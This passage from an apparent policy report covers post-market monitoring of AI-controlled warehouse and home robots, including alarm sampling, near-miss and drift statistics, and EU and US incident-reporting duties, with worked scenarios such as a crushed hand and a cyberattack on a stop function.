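Triage can also group similar alarms, so an engineer sees one case instead of 400 alarms about the same shiny bag. This saves much time, but the engineer could miss the one alarm in which a worker's hand was under the bag.

Random sampling is better for measuring rates. Reviewing a random 1% of alarms, or about 15,600, would show the share of true ones to within 0.7 percentage points, but would have a 99% chance of leaving out the single alarm that involved an injury. The maker should also sample runs without alarms. Among 10,000 of these, about 43 would be failures that the monitor missed, which is enough for a rough estimate of its detection rate.

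The reviewers must record what kind of error they find. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which count errors without separating false alarms from missed dangers can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. Four errors in 50,000 decisions could be four unnecessary stops or four missed people. Salako and Muhammad also want the reviewer to judge each case independently of the monitor's score. After a stop, this means using the recorded data to reconstruct what the robot would have done if it had not stopped, because a stop may have been unnecessary even if nobody got hurt.

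### Near misses as an early warning

Near misses are more common than injuries, so changes in their number show up sooner, but researchers have long disputed whether they predict injuries. In the 1930s, the American safety researcher Herbert Heinrich described a triangle with 300 near misses and 29 minor injuries for each major injury. If that ratio held for robots, a fleet with 200 near misses a year would average two major injuries every three years. But researchers have struggled to reproduce Heinrich's results, and there is no reason to think that robots follow the same ratio.

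American mine-safety records, which cover tens of thousands of sites, show that less serious incidents at a mine can help predict deaths there in a later year, though with significant caveats. A robot maker cannot yet repeat this analysis because a fleet with one injury a year provides too few injuries to study, so makers would have to pool their records.

*Stow* allows a limited check for damage to goods. Falls to the floor were the leading cause, accounting for more than a quarter of damage cases, so at least one fall in about 60 damaged something. Reducing falls would therefore reduce damage. But most damage had other causes, such as the robot bending a book's pages during insertion or crushing a light box in its gripper. A maker that counted only falls would have had no warning of that damage.

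Near misses are probably most useful when they share a cause with the injury the maker wants to prevent. An arm that often comes too close to people may eventually hit one, so breaches of the minimum distance are a sensible warning of collisions, but they provide no information about punctured cans.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a gradual change in the robot's behaviour or its surroundings, such as more missed detections after a warehouse dims its lights. Weekly counts vary by chance, so a maker needs a way to tell a lasting change from a bad week. One established method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up the excess over a reference level:

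S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of near misses in week t, and k is a reference level between the normal count and the count the maker wants to detect. The sum S_t never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise. The maker investigates when S_t reaches a limit h.

Suppose the fleet normally has four near misses a week, and the maker wants to detect a doubling to eight. It sets k = 6 and h = 6. If every week after the change had exactly eight near misses, the sum would rise to 2, 4 and then 6, and the alarm would come at the end of the third week. With random variation, the average delay is about 3.6 weeks. While the rate stays at four, a false alarm comes about once every seven years. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm after any week with 11 or more near misses, gives about as few false alarms but takes 5.4 weeks on average to detect the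 doubling.

In 3.6 weeks, the fleet completes about 1.7 million runs. For version C, the alarm would come only a few days before the next policy replaced the faulty one, and the new policy might have the same fault. The maker could react sooner by lowering h, though that would cause more false alarms, or by tracking a more frequent event, such as protective stops per thousand picks. The current settings would also rarely catch a rise from four near misses to five. A lower k would catch it, but more slowly.

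Drift at a single site is much harder to find. With 20 warehouses, each has one near miss every five weeks on average. If the rate doubled at one of them, the fleet's total would rise only from 4 to 4.2 a week. A separate CUSUM for each site would take a year or more to detect the doubling without raising the overall false alarm rate. This is one reason to collect information about layout and lighting changes directly from the employer.

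An alarm does not identify its cause. Near misses may double in November because the warehouse has hired seasonal staff, so the maker should also track how often people enter the robots' zones. If the maker instead tracks a failure monitor's alarms, the new conditions may have made the monitor less reliable, as in the tests by Rajaprakash and colleagues. Recalibrating the monitor could then stop the alarms without fixing the fault. For a frozen detector, the maker can first replay a fixed set of stored images through the installed software. If the detections match the original ones, the model still works as it did at the time of sale, and the maker can next check the cameras, the lighting and the people in the aisle.

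## When an event must be reported in the European Union

Once engineers have confirmed that an alarm is real, the maker has to decide whether to tell a public authority, and how quickly. Five EU rules can apply to a robot, each with its own trigger, deadline and recipient:

| Rule | Trigger | Time limit | Recipient | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Surveillance Regulation, Article 4 | Reason to believe that a product presents a risk | None stated | Market surveillance authorities | All versions of the fleet, already |
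| Machinery Regulation, Article 10(9) | Reason to believe that a machine does not conform, plus a risk | Immediately | Authorities of every member state where the maker sold it | Machinery sold from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 73, through delegated acts | Death or other serious harm linked to a high-risk AI system | 15, 10 or 2 days at most | Authority where the incident happened | High-risk AI in machinery, by 2 August 2028 |
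| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 20 | Death or serious injury caused by a consumer product | Without undue delay | Authority where the accident happened | Home robots, already |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | National cybersecurity team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | All versions, since 11 September 2026 |

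### From alarm to report

Somebody should first copy the robot's data and write down when the company learned of the event, because most of the deadlines depend on that moment. The maker can then work through four questions, starting with the shortest deadline:

1. Is there reliable evidence that somebody attacked the robot, or a system that can change its software? If so, a first report is due within 24 hours.
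2. Did anybody die or suffer serious harm? The maker of a home robot must report the accident without undue delay. A maker of machinery with high-risk AI will have a similar duty once the delegated acts apply.
3. Is there reason to believe that the robot does not conform, and does it present a risk? If so, the maker informs the authorities immediately.
4. If the robot does conform, is it still more dangerous than its purpose justifies? The Market Surveillance Regulation then requires a report.

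The maker should answer all four questions, because one event can require several reports. If every answer is no, the maker keeps the event in its own records and counts it in its fleet statistics.

### Non-conformity and risk

Article 10(9) of the European Union's Machinery Regulation does not make injury a condition for reporting. If replayed images show that the robots' detector overlooks people in dark uniforms, the maker must report this even if no robot has ever touched anyone. The notice must describe the non-conformity and what the maker has done about it.

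An injury does not prove that a robot fails to conform to the regulation. The regulation allows some risks to remain after good design, provided that the maker warns users about them. If an employer ignores the instructions and removes a guard, and the arm then injures a worker, the robot may still have met every requirement when it was sold.

The Market Surveillance Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 partly closes this gap. It requires a report whenever there is reason to believe that a product presents a risk, whether or not the product conforms. "Risk" here means a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The duty falls on the maker if it is based in the EU, and otherwise usually on the importer or the maker's authorised representative. The duty also applies to robots sold under the old Machinery Directive, which Article 10(9) probably does not cover.

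The words "reason to believe" concern the information a maker has, whatever its staff think. A maker therefore probably can't postpone the duty by leaving video clips unwatched. If clips of people the robot missed sat on the maker's server for three weeks, an authority could argue that it should have reported within days of their arrival. No company can treat each of 1.5 million alarms a year as a warning of danger, so a maker's best defence is to filter alarms by severity and set a deadline for reviewing those that pass the filter.

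When failures are rare, the maker can use statistics to judge whether they give it reason to believe the product does not conform. Suppose its technical documentation relies on performance level d for the person detector. At the highest failure rate that level allows, the example fleet would average 0.8 dangerous failures a year. A single failure is weak evidence of non-conformity, because the chance of at least one in a year would be 55%. Two in the same month are much stronger evidence, because the chance of that in any given month would be only about 0.2%. If engineers can reproduce the failure, the maker doesn't need this calculation, since the detector will also miss other people wearing the same clothes.

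The maker must send the notice to the authorities of every member state where it sold the machine. If it has customers in six member states, it must notify the authorities in all six, even if the fault appeared in only one. Importers have the same duty. The same duty applies to the maker of an arm sold as partly completed machinery, if the arm presents a risk under the requirements that apply to it. The arm's maker has no explicit duty to warn the integrators who built the arm into their robots, although it could hardly correct the fault without contacting them.

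### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

Article 73 of the AI Act uses the outcome as its trigger. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
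- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A near miss does not qualify, because it leads to none of these.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a fairly low threshold for serious harm to health. Any condition that requires a hospital stay qualifies, and so does a temporary impairment of a body function, so a badly sprained wrist could count. These criteria draw on EU guidance for medical devices.

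The draft treats an incident as the cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it, and a likely link is enough. Almost every injury from contact with a robot arm meets this test, because the arm would not have moved without a command from its controller.

The words "incident or malfunctioning" therefore matter more. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as documented. The robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in New Jersey, leading to 24 hospital visits, was operating as designed. If a high-risk AI system had controlled it, the maker could have argued that this was not a serious incident. That would defeat the purpose of the rule, which the draft describes as an early warning system. The draft's examples also include "unexpected system behaviour". The final guidance would be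 clearer if it stated that harm from a system working as designed also counts.

The draft leaves out harm caused by users' unexpected errors but includes harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching in to free a jammed box.

### Deadlines and the ban on altering the system

The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the AI system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if somebody has died. The provider may submit an incomplete first report if it needs to in order to meet the deadline.

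The limit falls to two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. According to the draft, the event must also be a serious incident. If a maker installs the same faulty detector in three countries and it seriously injures someone there, the two-day limit could arguably apply, so it would be safer to plan for it.

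The provider must investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. The draft's examples of such alterations include software updates, replaced hardware and changed log files.

A maker can break this rule unintentionally. In version C, the monthly update would overwrite the policy that was running at the time of the accident, and the video loop would record over the footage within days. The maker should therefore block updates to the robot involved and copy its data the same day. Switching the robot off does not change the model, provided that nothing important is stored only in temporary memory. An urgent correction need not take long, because Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission.

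The authority has seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures. Under the draft, the provider should also answer the authority's questions within 24 hours.

### Which parts bind machinery makers

The guidance on Article 73 still appears to be a draft. The European Commission's consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. A later Commission text, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists the guidance among the documents to be developed during 2026. The draft is unfinished; for example, it breaks off where it should explain when a provider must contact its notified body.

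The draft is also out of date on machinery, which it lists among the products subject to Article 73. Because the European Union has moved machinery to Section B, a robot maker has no legal duty to meet the reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. Until the delegated acts apply, the draft is mainly useful as a sign of what the Commission may write in them.

The delegated acts will have to reconcile these deadlines with Article 10(9), which requires immediate notice regardless of severity. A maker that finds a dangerous fault on the second day after an accident could not wait until the fifteenth to report it. The acts also need a way for the maker to learn of the incident. The draft interprets the AI Act's duty on users to inform the provider "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the user must take over the provider's reporting duties. Both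 rules depend on Article 26, which the Commission's mandate for machinery omits.

### Accidents with home robots

The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers products that are intended for consumers or that consumers are likely to use. If a product has its own EU safety law, most of the regulation's duties on manufacturers do not apply, but Article 20, on accidents, still does. Article 20 therefore applies to home robots, whether they count as machinery or household appliances, and to other consumer machinery such as robot lawnmowers, but not to warehouse robots.

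The maker must report any death or serious effect on somebody's health or safety that its product caused, even if the effect is temporary or the maker has not found a fault in the robot. The maker must submit the report through an online portal, the Safety Business Gateway, and include the circumstances of the accident if it knows them.

As a result, the maker of the home robot already has a duty to report accidents that the makers of versions A to C lack, although its controller is not high-risk under the AI Act. But the maker can report only the accidents it knows about. Shops and importers must pass on what they hear about accidents, but the owner does not have to tell anyone. If a robot traps a child's finger and the parents return the robot as unwanted, the maker may never learn of the accident.

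### Attacks on the robot's software

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, which include any robot that connects to a network or another device. Its main requirements apply from December 2027, but the duty to report two kinds of event already applies, including for robots sold earlier.

An actively exploited vulnerability is a flaw for which there is "reliable evidence that it has been abused by a malicious ...", according to the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026). A severe incident is one that seriously affects the product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of one that compromises a product's availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality. A flaw that the maker's own testers find and that no attacker has used triggers neither reporting duty.

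According to Brombach, an attack confined to a company's development systems matters only if it could compromise products in use. In version C, an intruder on the training server could add a harmful policy to the next monthly update. The maker may therefore have to report such an attack before any robot's behaviour has changed.

The maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due no later than 14 days after a correction is available for a vulnerability, or within one month of the fuller notification for an incident. The maker files each report once, through a shared platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) described the platform as live in mid-September.

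The platform sends the information to ENISA and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the maker has its main establishment. That team passes it on to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the team can delay this in exceptional cases for cybersecurity reasons. The notification is confidential, although Brombach calls it a "public report". The maker must inform affected users separately.

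### A crushed hand

Suppose a version B robot crushes a worker's hand against a shelf on a Monday in March 2027. The employer knows within minutes. The robot logs an unexpected contact and saves a clip, which reaches the maker the same day if the warehouse has a connection. At an offline site, the maker depends on the employer to call, which the contract in the maker's monitoring plan requires within a day. In this example, the employer calls on Tuesday.

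The employer reports the accident under national workplace law. In Germany, for instance, the employer has three days to notify the accident insurer if the worker will be unfit for work for more than three days. This report does not go to the robot's maker.

On Thursday, the maker replays the images and finds that the detector missed the hand. It now clearly has reason to believe that the robot does not conform, and must immediately inform the authorities in every country where it sold the model. An authority could argue that the duty began on Tuesday, since the detector was meant to prevent this kind of injury. The maker would be wise to send a short notice on Tuesday and explain the cause later.

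If the accident happened after August 2028 and the delegated acts had copied Article 73, a hand injury that needed hospital treatment would be a serious incident. The 15-day limit would start on Tuesday, but Thursday's finding would make the report due immediately. If the replay showed instead that the detector registered the hand and a worn brake stopped the arm too late, the AI system would probably not be the cause. The maker would still have to report the brake if its early wear meant the robot did not conform.

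### A near miss caught by the scanner

When a worker walks round a corner towards a version A robot and the certified scanner stops the arm, nobody has to report the stop to an authority, because the protection worked and nobody was hurt. The safety controller logs a protective stop, the worker may fill in a near-miss form, and the maker sees the stop in its weekly totals. If each robot had one such stop per working day, the fleet would have 50,000 a year. Reporting them all would give authorities far more reports than they could read.

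The maker may have to report the event if the log shows that the worker came closer than the minimum distance while the arm was still moving. In that case, either the scanner's zone is too small or the arm stops too slowly. If the robot had this fault when it left the factory, the maker has reason to believe that it does not conform, and the duty to inform the authorities begins when a reviewer sees the distance. If the employer shrank the zone, the maker's first step is to warn the employer.

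Because companies do not report ordinary near misses to authorities, member states have little to send when the Commission collects data on "close calls". The next collection is due in July 2030.

### A dropped load

A version A robot drops a case of olive oil, and the bottles break in the aisle. Warehouse staff find the mess. The robot logs a failed run and a sudden change in joint torque, so the maker learns of the drop when somebody reviews the clip.

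Article 10(9) covers risks to property "where appropriate", but whether the maker must report depends mainly on where the case fell. The Machinery Regulation requires precautions against falling objects. If the risk assessment covered such drops and people were kept out from under the arm, the robot may conform, and the broken bottles are a matter between the maker and its customer. If the case fell where workers normally walk, the drop may show a risk to people that the maker overlooked. The maker would then have to inform the authorities as soon as the clip gave it reason to believe there was such a risk, even though the drop damaged only goods.

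Article 73 would not apply to version A's policy, because that policy is not high-risk. For version B's picking policy, whose status is uncertain, the draft guidance could require reports of minor damage. It treats damage to property as serious if the item can no longer serve its purpose, and says the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. A smashed jar of jam meets both conditions. If the fleet damaged goods as often as Amazon's stowing robot and each damaged item were unusable, the maker would have to file more than 230 reports per working day. A footnote in the draft suggests also considering the scale of the harm and its monetary value, which would exclude the jam. The delegated acts should set a minimum value.

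### A stop function disabled by an intruder

At 06:00 on a Monday, the daily checksum comparison shows changed safety settings on ten version B robots at one warehouse. The mismatch is enough reason to stop the robots, but it is not yet reliable evidence of an attack, because a technician could have changed the settings. At 14:00, an engineer finds that an outsider used a flaw in the remote maintenance software to disable the protective stop.

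Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker must send an early warning by 14:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 14:00 on Thursday. Counting the deadlines from 06:00 would avoid a dispute about when the maker became aware. The maker must also tell the warehouse operator, and probably every other customer whose robots have the same flaw.

The maker must also report to the machinery authorities. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could create a hazard, so a successful attack on the stop function is a strong reason to believe that the robots do not conform, and they plainly present a risk. The maker should not assume that the cybersecurity team will forward its first report to machinery inspectors. For robots sold before 20 January 2027, the legal basis for the notice would be the Market Surveillance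 Regulation.

If the employer belongs to a sector covered by the EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity, such as food distribution, it also has to report a significant disruption, on a similar schedule of 24 hours, 72 hours and one month. If the intruder also viewed camera footage of workers, whoever controls that data normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority.

At the four offline warehouses, an intruder with a memory stick could disable the stop function and go unnoticed until a technician next collects the data. The maker would still meet the 24-hour deadline, because the 24 hours start only when the maker becomes aware of the attack.

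## Reporting and monitoring duties in the United States

In the United States, the duty to report an accident depends largely on where the robot works. If a home robot injures someone, the companies that made, imported and sold it may have to tell a federal agency within a day. If a warehouse robot causes the same injury, only the employer may have to report it. Unlike Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, neither set of rules contains a general duty to monitor robots after they are sold.

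### Home robots

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act covers products that companies make or sell for consumers, so it applies to version D of the example fleet and not to the warehouse versions. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if it obtains information that reasonably supports any of these conclusions:

- The product does not comply with a safety rule, or with a voluntary standard that CPSC formally relied on instead of writing a rule.
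- The product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public.
- The product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

CPSC has no safety rule specific to home robots, so the second and third conclusions matter most.

CPSC's definition of a defect, in Part 1115 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), suits neural networks well. One of its examples is a garage exhaust fan that should start when carbon monoxide builds up but doesn't. The fan is defective even though nobody knows why it fails, because people rely on it. By the same reasoning, if a robot is supposed to stop for a child's hand and doesn't, the maker cannot delay reporting until it understands the network's error. A product can also be defective when built exactly as designed, so a maker could not escape the reporting duty by showing that the robot worked as intended. The EU's draft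 guidance on serious incidents leaves that argument open.

A product feature can be dangerous without being a defect. A knife has to be sharp, and a robot that carries laundry baskets has to be strong enough to hurt somebody. CPSC weighs the feature's usefulness against its risk, and considers how obvious the danger is, whether the maker could foresee misuse, and who is exposed. A home robot works around children, who will not recognise many of its dangers.

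CPSC tells companies to report a hazard even if they have heard of no actual harm, so a near miss can be enough. Companies must also consider information from sources such as complaints, lawsuits, returned products, engineering data and experience abroad. A maker that reports an accident in a home to a European authority therefore has to check whether it must also report to CPSC.

None of this requires the maker to collect data from people's homes. CPSC does assume a company knows what it would have learned by checking complaints with due care. But if the video stays on the robot and nobody complains, the maker has nothing to check. A maker that collects less data therefore has less to report, as is also true under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

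### Deadlines and penalties

Companies must report "immediately", which the Code of Federal Regulations defines as within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. If a company is unsure whether information is reportable, it may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, CPSC presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Ten working days should be enough to replay the recorded images through a detector, but perhaps not to find out why the detector failed.

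A company may deny in its report that the product is defective, and CPSC must keep the report confidential in most cases. Both rules make it easier for companies to report, but confidentiality also means that a second robot maker using the same faulty detector may not hear about the problem.

Under the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* provision, a company that knowingly fails to report commits a separate offence for each product involved. A company is treated as knowing what a reasonable company would have known. CPSC's *Civil Penalties; Notice of Adjusted Maximum Amounts* (2021) set the maximum at $120,000 per offence and $17.15 million for a related series of offences, so a maker would reach the higher maximum with 143 robots. The next five-yearly adjustment was due on 1 December 2026.

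A recent case involved treadmills that, like a home robot, could move when the user did not expect it. Johnson Health Tech Trading received at least 874 reports of treadmills that suddenly changed speed or stopped, 71 of them with injuries. According to CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Agrees to Pay $16.875 Million Civil Penalty* (2026), the company changed its production twice in 2021 to reduce the hazard but did not immediately report it. CPSC's *Johnson Health Tech Trading Recalls Horizon Fitness Treadmills Due to Fall Hazard* (2022) describes the remedy in the eventual recall, a software repair on a USB stick.

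CPSC lists safety-related production and design changes among the information a company should evaluate, which matters for a maker that retrains its robots every month. If an engineer describes an update as "keeps the arm further from children", that note may later be evidence that the maker knew of a hazard. Before sending out the update, the maker should check whether it has to report.

The settlement also requires the treadmill company to appoint a product safety professional, make sure someone reviews its injury data, and report on its compliance programme every year for three years. In effect, CPSC imposed a monitoring duty on one company after a breach, although the law does not require every company to monitor its products before any breach occurs.

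### CPSC in 2026

CPSC has up to five commissioners. President Trump removed the three Democrats in May 2025, and one of the two Republicans resigned that August, leaving Peter Feldman as acting chairman and sole commissioner, with nearly all of the commission's powers delegated to the chair. As of April 2026, no court had decided whether this delegation was legal, according to *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions* (2026), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

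CPSC regained its quorum on 8 September 2026, when Brien Lorenze joined Feldman and Karen Sessions, according to the agency's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Feldman's term ended in October, but the law allows him to stay for up to another year. The dismissed members lost their case on appeal, and a judge closed it on 30 November, as Bicycle Retailer's *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026) reports. The president's proposal to move CPSC's work into the health department would need an act of Congress.

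Observers disagree on what this means for enforcement. The agency's budget request for 2026 covered 459 full-time staff, down from about 545 in 2024, and Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) reports that some former employees feared it was weaker than ever. But LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026) reports that annual recalls rose by nearly 93% from 2021 to 2025, and that CPSC plans to review every recall for late reporting. Both accounts can be true, because a small agency can check dates on a complaint file fairly easily, whereas finding out what a neural network will do around a toddler takes specialists and test equipment.

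CPSC had issued no safety rule for humanoids or other general-purpose home robots by early December 2026. In a speech to the toy industry, published by CPSC as *Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Feldman said the agency's authority covers only physical injury caused by a product's physical characteristics or operation. That would include a crushed finger but not the distress of a child frightened by a robot.

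A different agency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), took the broadest federal action on home robots in 2026. It blocked imports of new foreign "advanced robotic devices" from 28 July, a category that includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* (2026). The reasons were security and domestic manufacturing, and the ban does not require manufacturers of permitted robots to report injuries.

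### Robots at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. An employer must report a worker's death to OSHA within 8 hours of learning of it. The limit is 24 hours for a hospital admission for treatment, an amputation or the loss of an eye. A death must be reported only if it occurs within 30 days of the accident, and the other three only if they occur within 24 hours of the accident.

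Most employers with more than ten workers must also keep a log of less serious injuries, including those that need more than first aid or keep somebody off work. They must make each entry within seven days and keep the log for five years. They do not have to record near misses or send the log to the robot's maker.

About half the states run their own workplace safety programmes, which must be at least as effective as OSHA's and can be stricter. California, for example, requires employers to report serious injuries as well as deaths immediately, and within 8 hours at the latest.

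Federal law also has a general duty clause, which applies where no specific standard covers a hazard. It requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must show, among other things, that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed.

A learned controller makes recognition harder to prove. An employer may know that robot arms can crush hands without knowing that this robot's detector misses people in dark uniforms. If the maker warns the employer about the fault, the employer can no longer plausibly claim ignorance and has to act, for example by changing the uniforms or taking the robots out of the aisle. Monitoring by the maker could make the employer's duty much easier to enforce, but the clause does not require the maker to monitor.

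OSHA's technical manual gives separate, non-binding advice to manufacturers, integrators and operators. According to *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, a summary of the guidance by the law firm Orr & Reno, employers should track a robot's safety over time. The binding rules that OSHA lists for robots are general ones, such as machine guarding and lockout/tagout (cutting off and locking a machine's power before maintenance). Employers must inspect their lockout procedures at least once a year and certify that they did so. This inspection checks whether technicians isolate the power correctly, but not how the robot moves when the power is on.

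No general federal rule requires the maker of a warehouse robot to log the robot's behaviour, monitor it in use or report an injury. Some parts have their own rules. For example, the manufacturer of a robot's laser scanner must report accidental radiation exposure to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No equivalent rule covers the robot's arm, although the arm is much more likely to injure someone.

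OSHA regulates one group of manufacturers, chemical makers, to protect other companies' workers. They must supply safety data sheets and update them within three months of learning significant new information about a hazard. A similar rule for robots could require makers to correct their safety information when fleet data reveals a new danger. Robot makers might challenge such a rule in court, since OSHA has more explicit powers over information about toxic substances than over machines.

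### What courts expect after a sale

Workers' compensation pays for a worker's injury and replaces most lawsuits against the employer, but the worker can still sue the robot's maker. Lawsuits against makers create the main legal pressure on those who make versions A to C to act on what they learn after the sale.

In a negligence case, the worker argues that the maker failed to take reasonable care. The maker might have tested the detector too little before the sale, or learned of a danger later and kept quiet. The second argument relies on a post-sale duty to warn, which many states recognise. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, considers four factors:

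1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the cost of the warning.

A maker with a connected fleet easily meets the second and third factors, because it knows where its robots are and can message every customer in minutes. Much of the older case law, by contrast, concerns machines that had changed owners several times before someone was injured.

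The first factor raises the question of whether sellers must monitor their products after sale. According to the Restatement's commentary, constant monitoring in the field is too burdensome for most sellers, with prescription drugs and medical devices as the traditional exception. That reasoning is less convincing for a company that already downloads data on millions of picks to train its next model than it was when monitoring meant sending engineers to visit customers. A worker's lawyer could ask why the company searched the data for dropped boxes but never for people standing too close to the arm.

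States differ considerably:

| State | Position | What it could mean for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | By statute, a maker that learns of a danger after manufacture, or should have, must act with reasonable care in issuing warnings | Unwatched clips may count against the maker |
| New York | In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the court held that a maker may have to warn of dangers created by users' modifications | The maker should warn if it sees employers shrinking the scanner's zones |
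| Wisconsin | In *Kozlowski v. John E. Smith's Sons* (1979), the court distinguished a specialised industrial machine from mass-market household goods | The duty may be stronger for warehouse robots than for home robots |
| Illinois | In *Jablonski v. Ford* (2011), the court declined to require warnings about a danger the maker could not have known of at the time of sale | A fault first discovered in fleet data may create no duty to warn |

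Software updates complicate the Illinois position. If the maker installs a new control policy on a robot in June, a court could judge it by what it knew in June instead of what it knew when it sold the robot. A maker that keeps supplying software may therefore have a continuing duty even in a state that rejects one for ordinary machines.

Lawsuits are also limited as a safety system because they begin after somebody gets hurt, often take years and frequently end in confidential settlements. Section 37 of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer of consumer products to report to CPSC when three lawsuits over death or grievous injury from the same model end in settlements or judgments for the injured side within a set two-year period, but there is no equivalent requirement for warehouse robots.

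A product liability litigator writing in CLM, a publication for the insurance claims and litigation industry, argues that the usual claims of defective design, defective manufacture and inadequate warning all apply to home robots, but none fits them well. The "design" of a robot that keeps learning is hard to identify, so the injured person first has to establish which version of the network was running.

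### Medical devices and automated vehicles

Two other American sectors do require reports from manufacturers, and either could serve as a model for warehouse robots:

| Sector | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Are reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer products | Manufacturer, importer, distributor, retailer | Information suggesting a hazardous defect or unreasonable risk | 24 hours | Usually not |
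| Workplaces | Employer | Death, hospital admission, amputation, loss of an eye | 8 or 24 hours | Partly |
| Medical devices | Manufacturer, importer, hospital | Death, serious injury, some malfunctions | 30 days for most manufacturer reports | Mostly |
| Automated vehicles | Companies named in a federal order | Certain crashes soon after the automated system was in use | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes | Partly |

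A medical device manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. Under such a rule, the maker of version B would have to report that the detector missed a person inside the stopping distance, even if the arm touched nobody. Manufacturers have five working days to report some events that require urgent action.

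Hospitals must tell a medical device's manufacturer about deaths and serious injuries linked to the device within 10 working days. A similar rule for robots would require a warehouse operator to tell the robot's maker about a crushed hand, which makers can now require only by contract. The FDA can also order manufacturers of certain higher-risk devices to carry out post-market surveillance. An agency with that power over robots could make a company measure how often its detector misses people.

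The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires crash reports for automated vehicles under a standing general order, which it last amended in 2025. Companies must report certain crashes if the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds before impact, even if the software switched itself off a second before the crash. They do not first have to decide whether the system malfunctioned or caused the crash.

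A similar order for robots could cover every injury that needs hospital treatment and occurs within 30 seconds after a learned controller moves the robot. If the robot that punctured the can of bear repellent had used such a controller, its maker would have had to report the accident even though the robot was operating as designed. But the order would not cover near misses, and it could miss delayed harm.

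The vehicle order also requires companies to report crashes but does not require every company to report how far its vehicles drive, so readers cannot use the published counts to compare companies' crash rates per mile. A robot order should require companies to report operating hours as well.

The best rule for robots would probably combine the vehicle order's trigger for injuries with the device rule's trigger for malfunctions. For home robots, CPSC could do part of this without a new law. The Consumer Product Safety Act already lets it issue rules requiring manufacturers to keep records, and general orders demanding written reports for a specific regulatory purpose. For warehouse robots, Congress would probably have to act, because OSHA's reporting powers mainly concern employers.

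### Bills in 2026

The Consumer Advocacy and Protection (CAP) Act, set out in Senator Peter Welch's *CAP Act of 2026 Bill Text* (2026), would raise the maximum penalty for late reporting to $250,000 per violation and remove the cap on a related series of violations. For a maker with 10,000 home robots, the theoretical maximum would rise from $17.15 million to $2.5 billion, although the CPSC must consider factors such as the severity of the risk. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Mullin Introduce Legislation to Enhance Consumer Protection* (2026) announced the House version on 20 November.

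The bill concerns penalties and is not specific to robots, so it would not create a duty to monitor them. It would give makers more reason to report what they already know, but could also strengthen their incentive to collect less data.

In Maryland, a bipartisan group of legislators proposed an Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act in February 2026. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)*, the bill covers devices that use machine learning and similar techniques and are marketed to children or used mainly by them. A robot dog for a seven-year-old could qualify, but a laundry robot or a warehouse arm would not.

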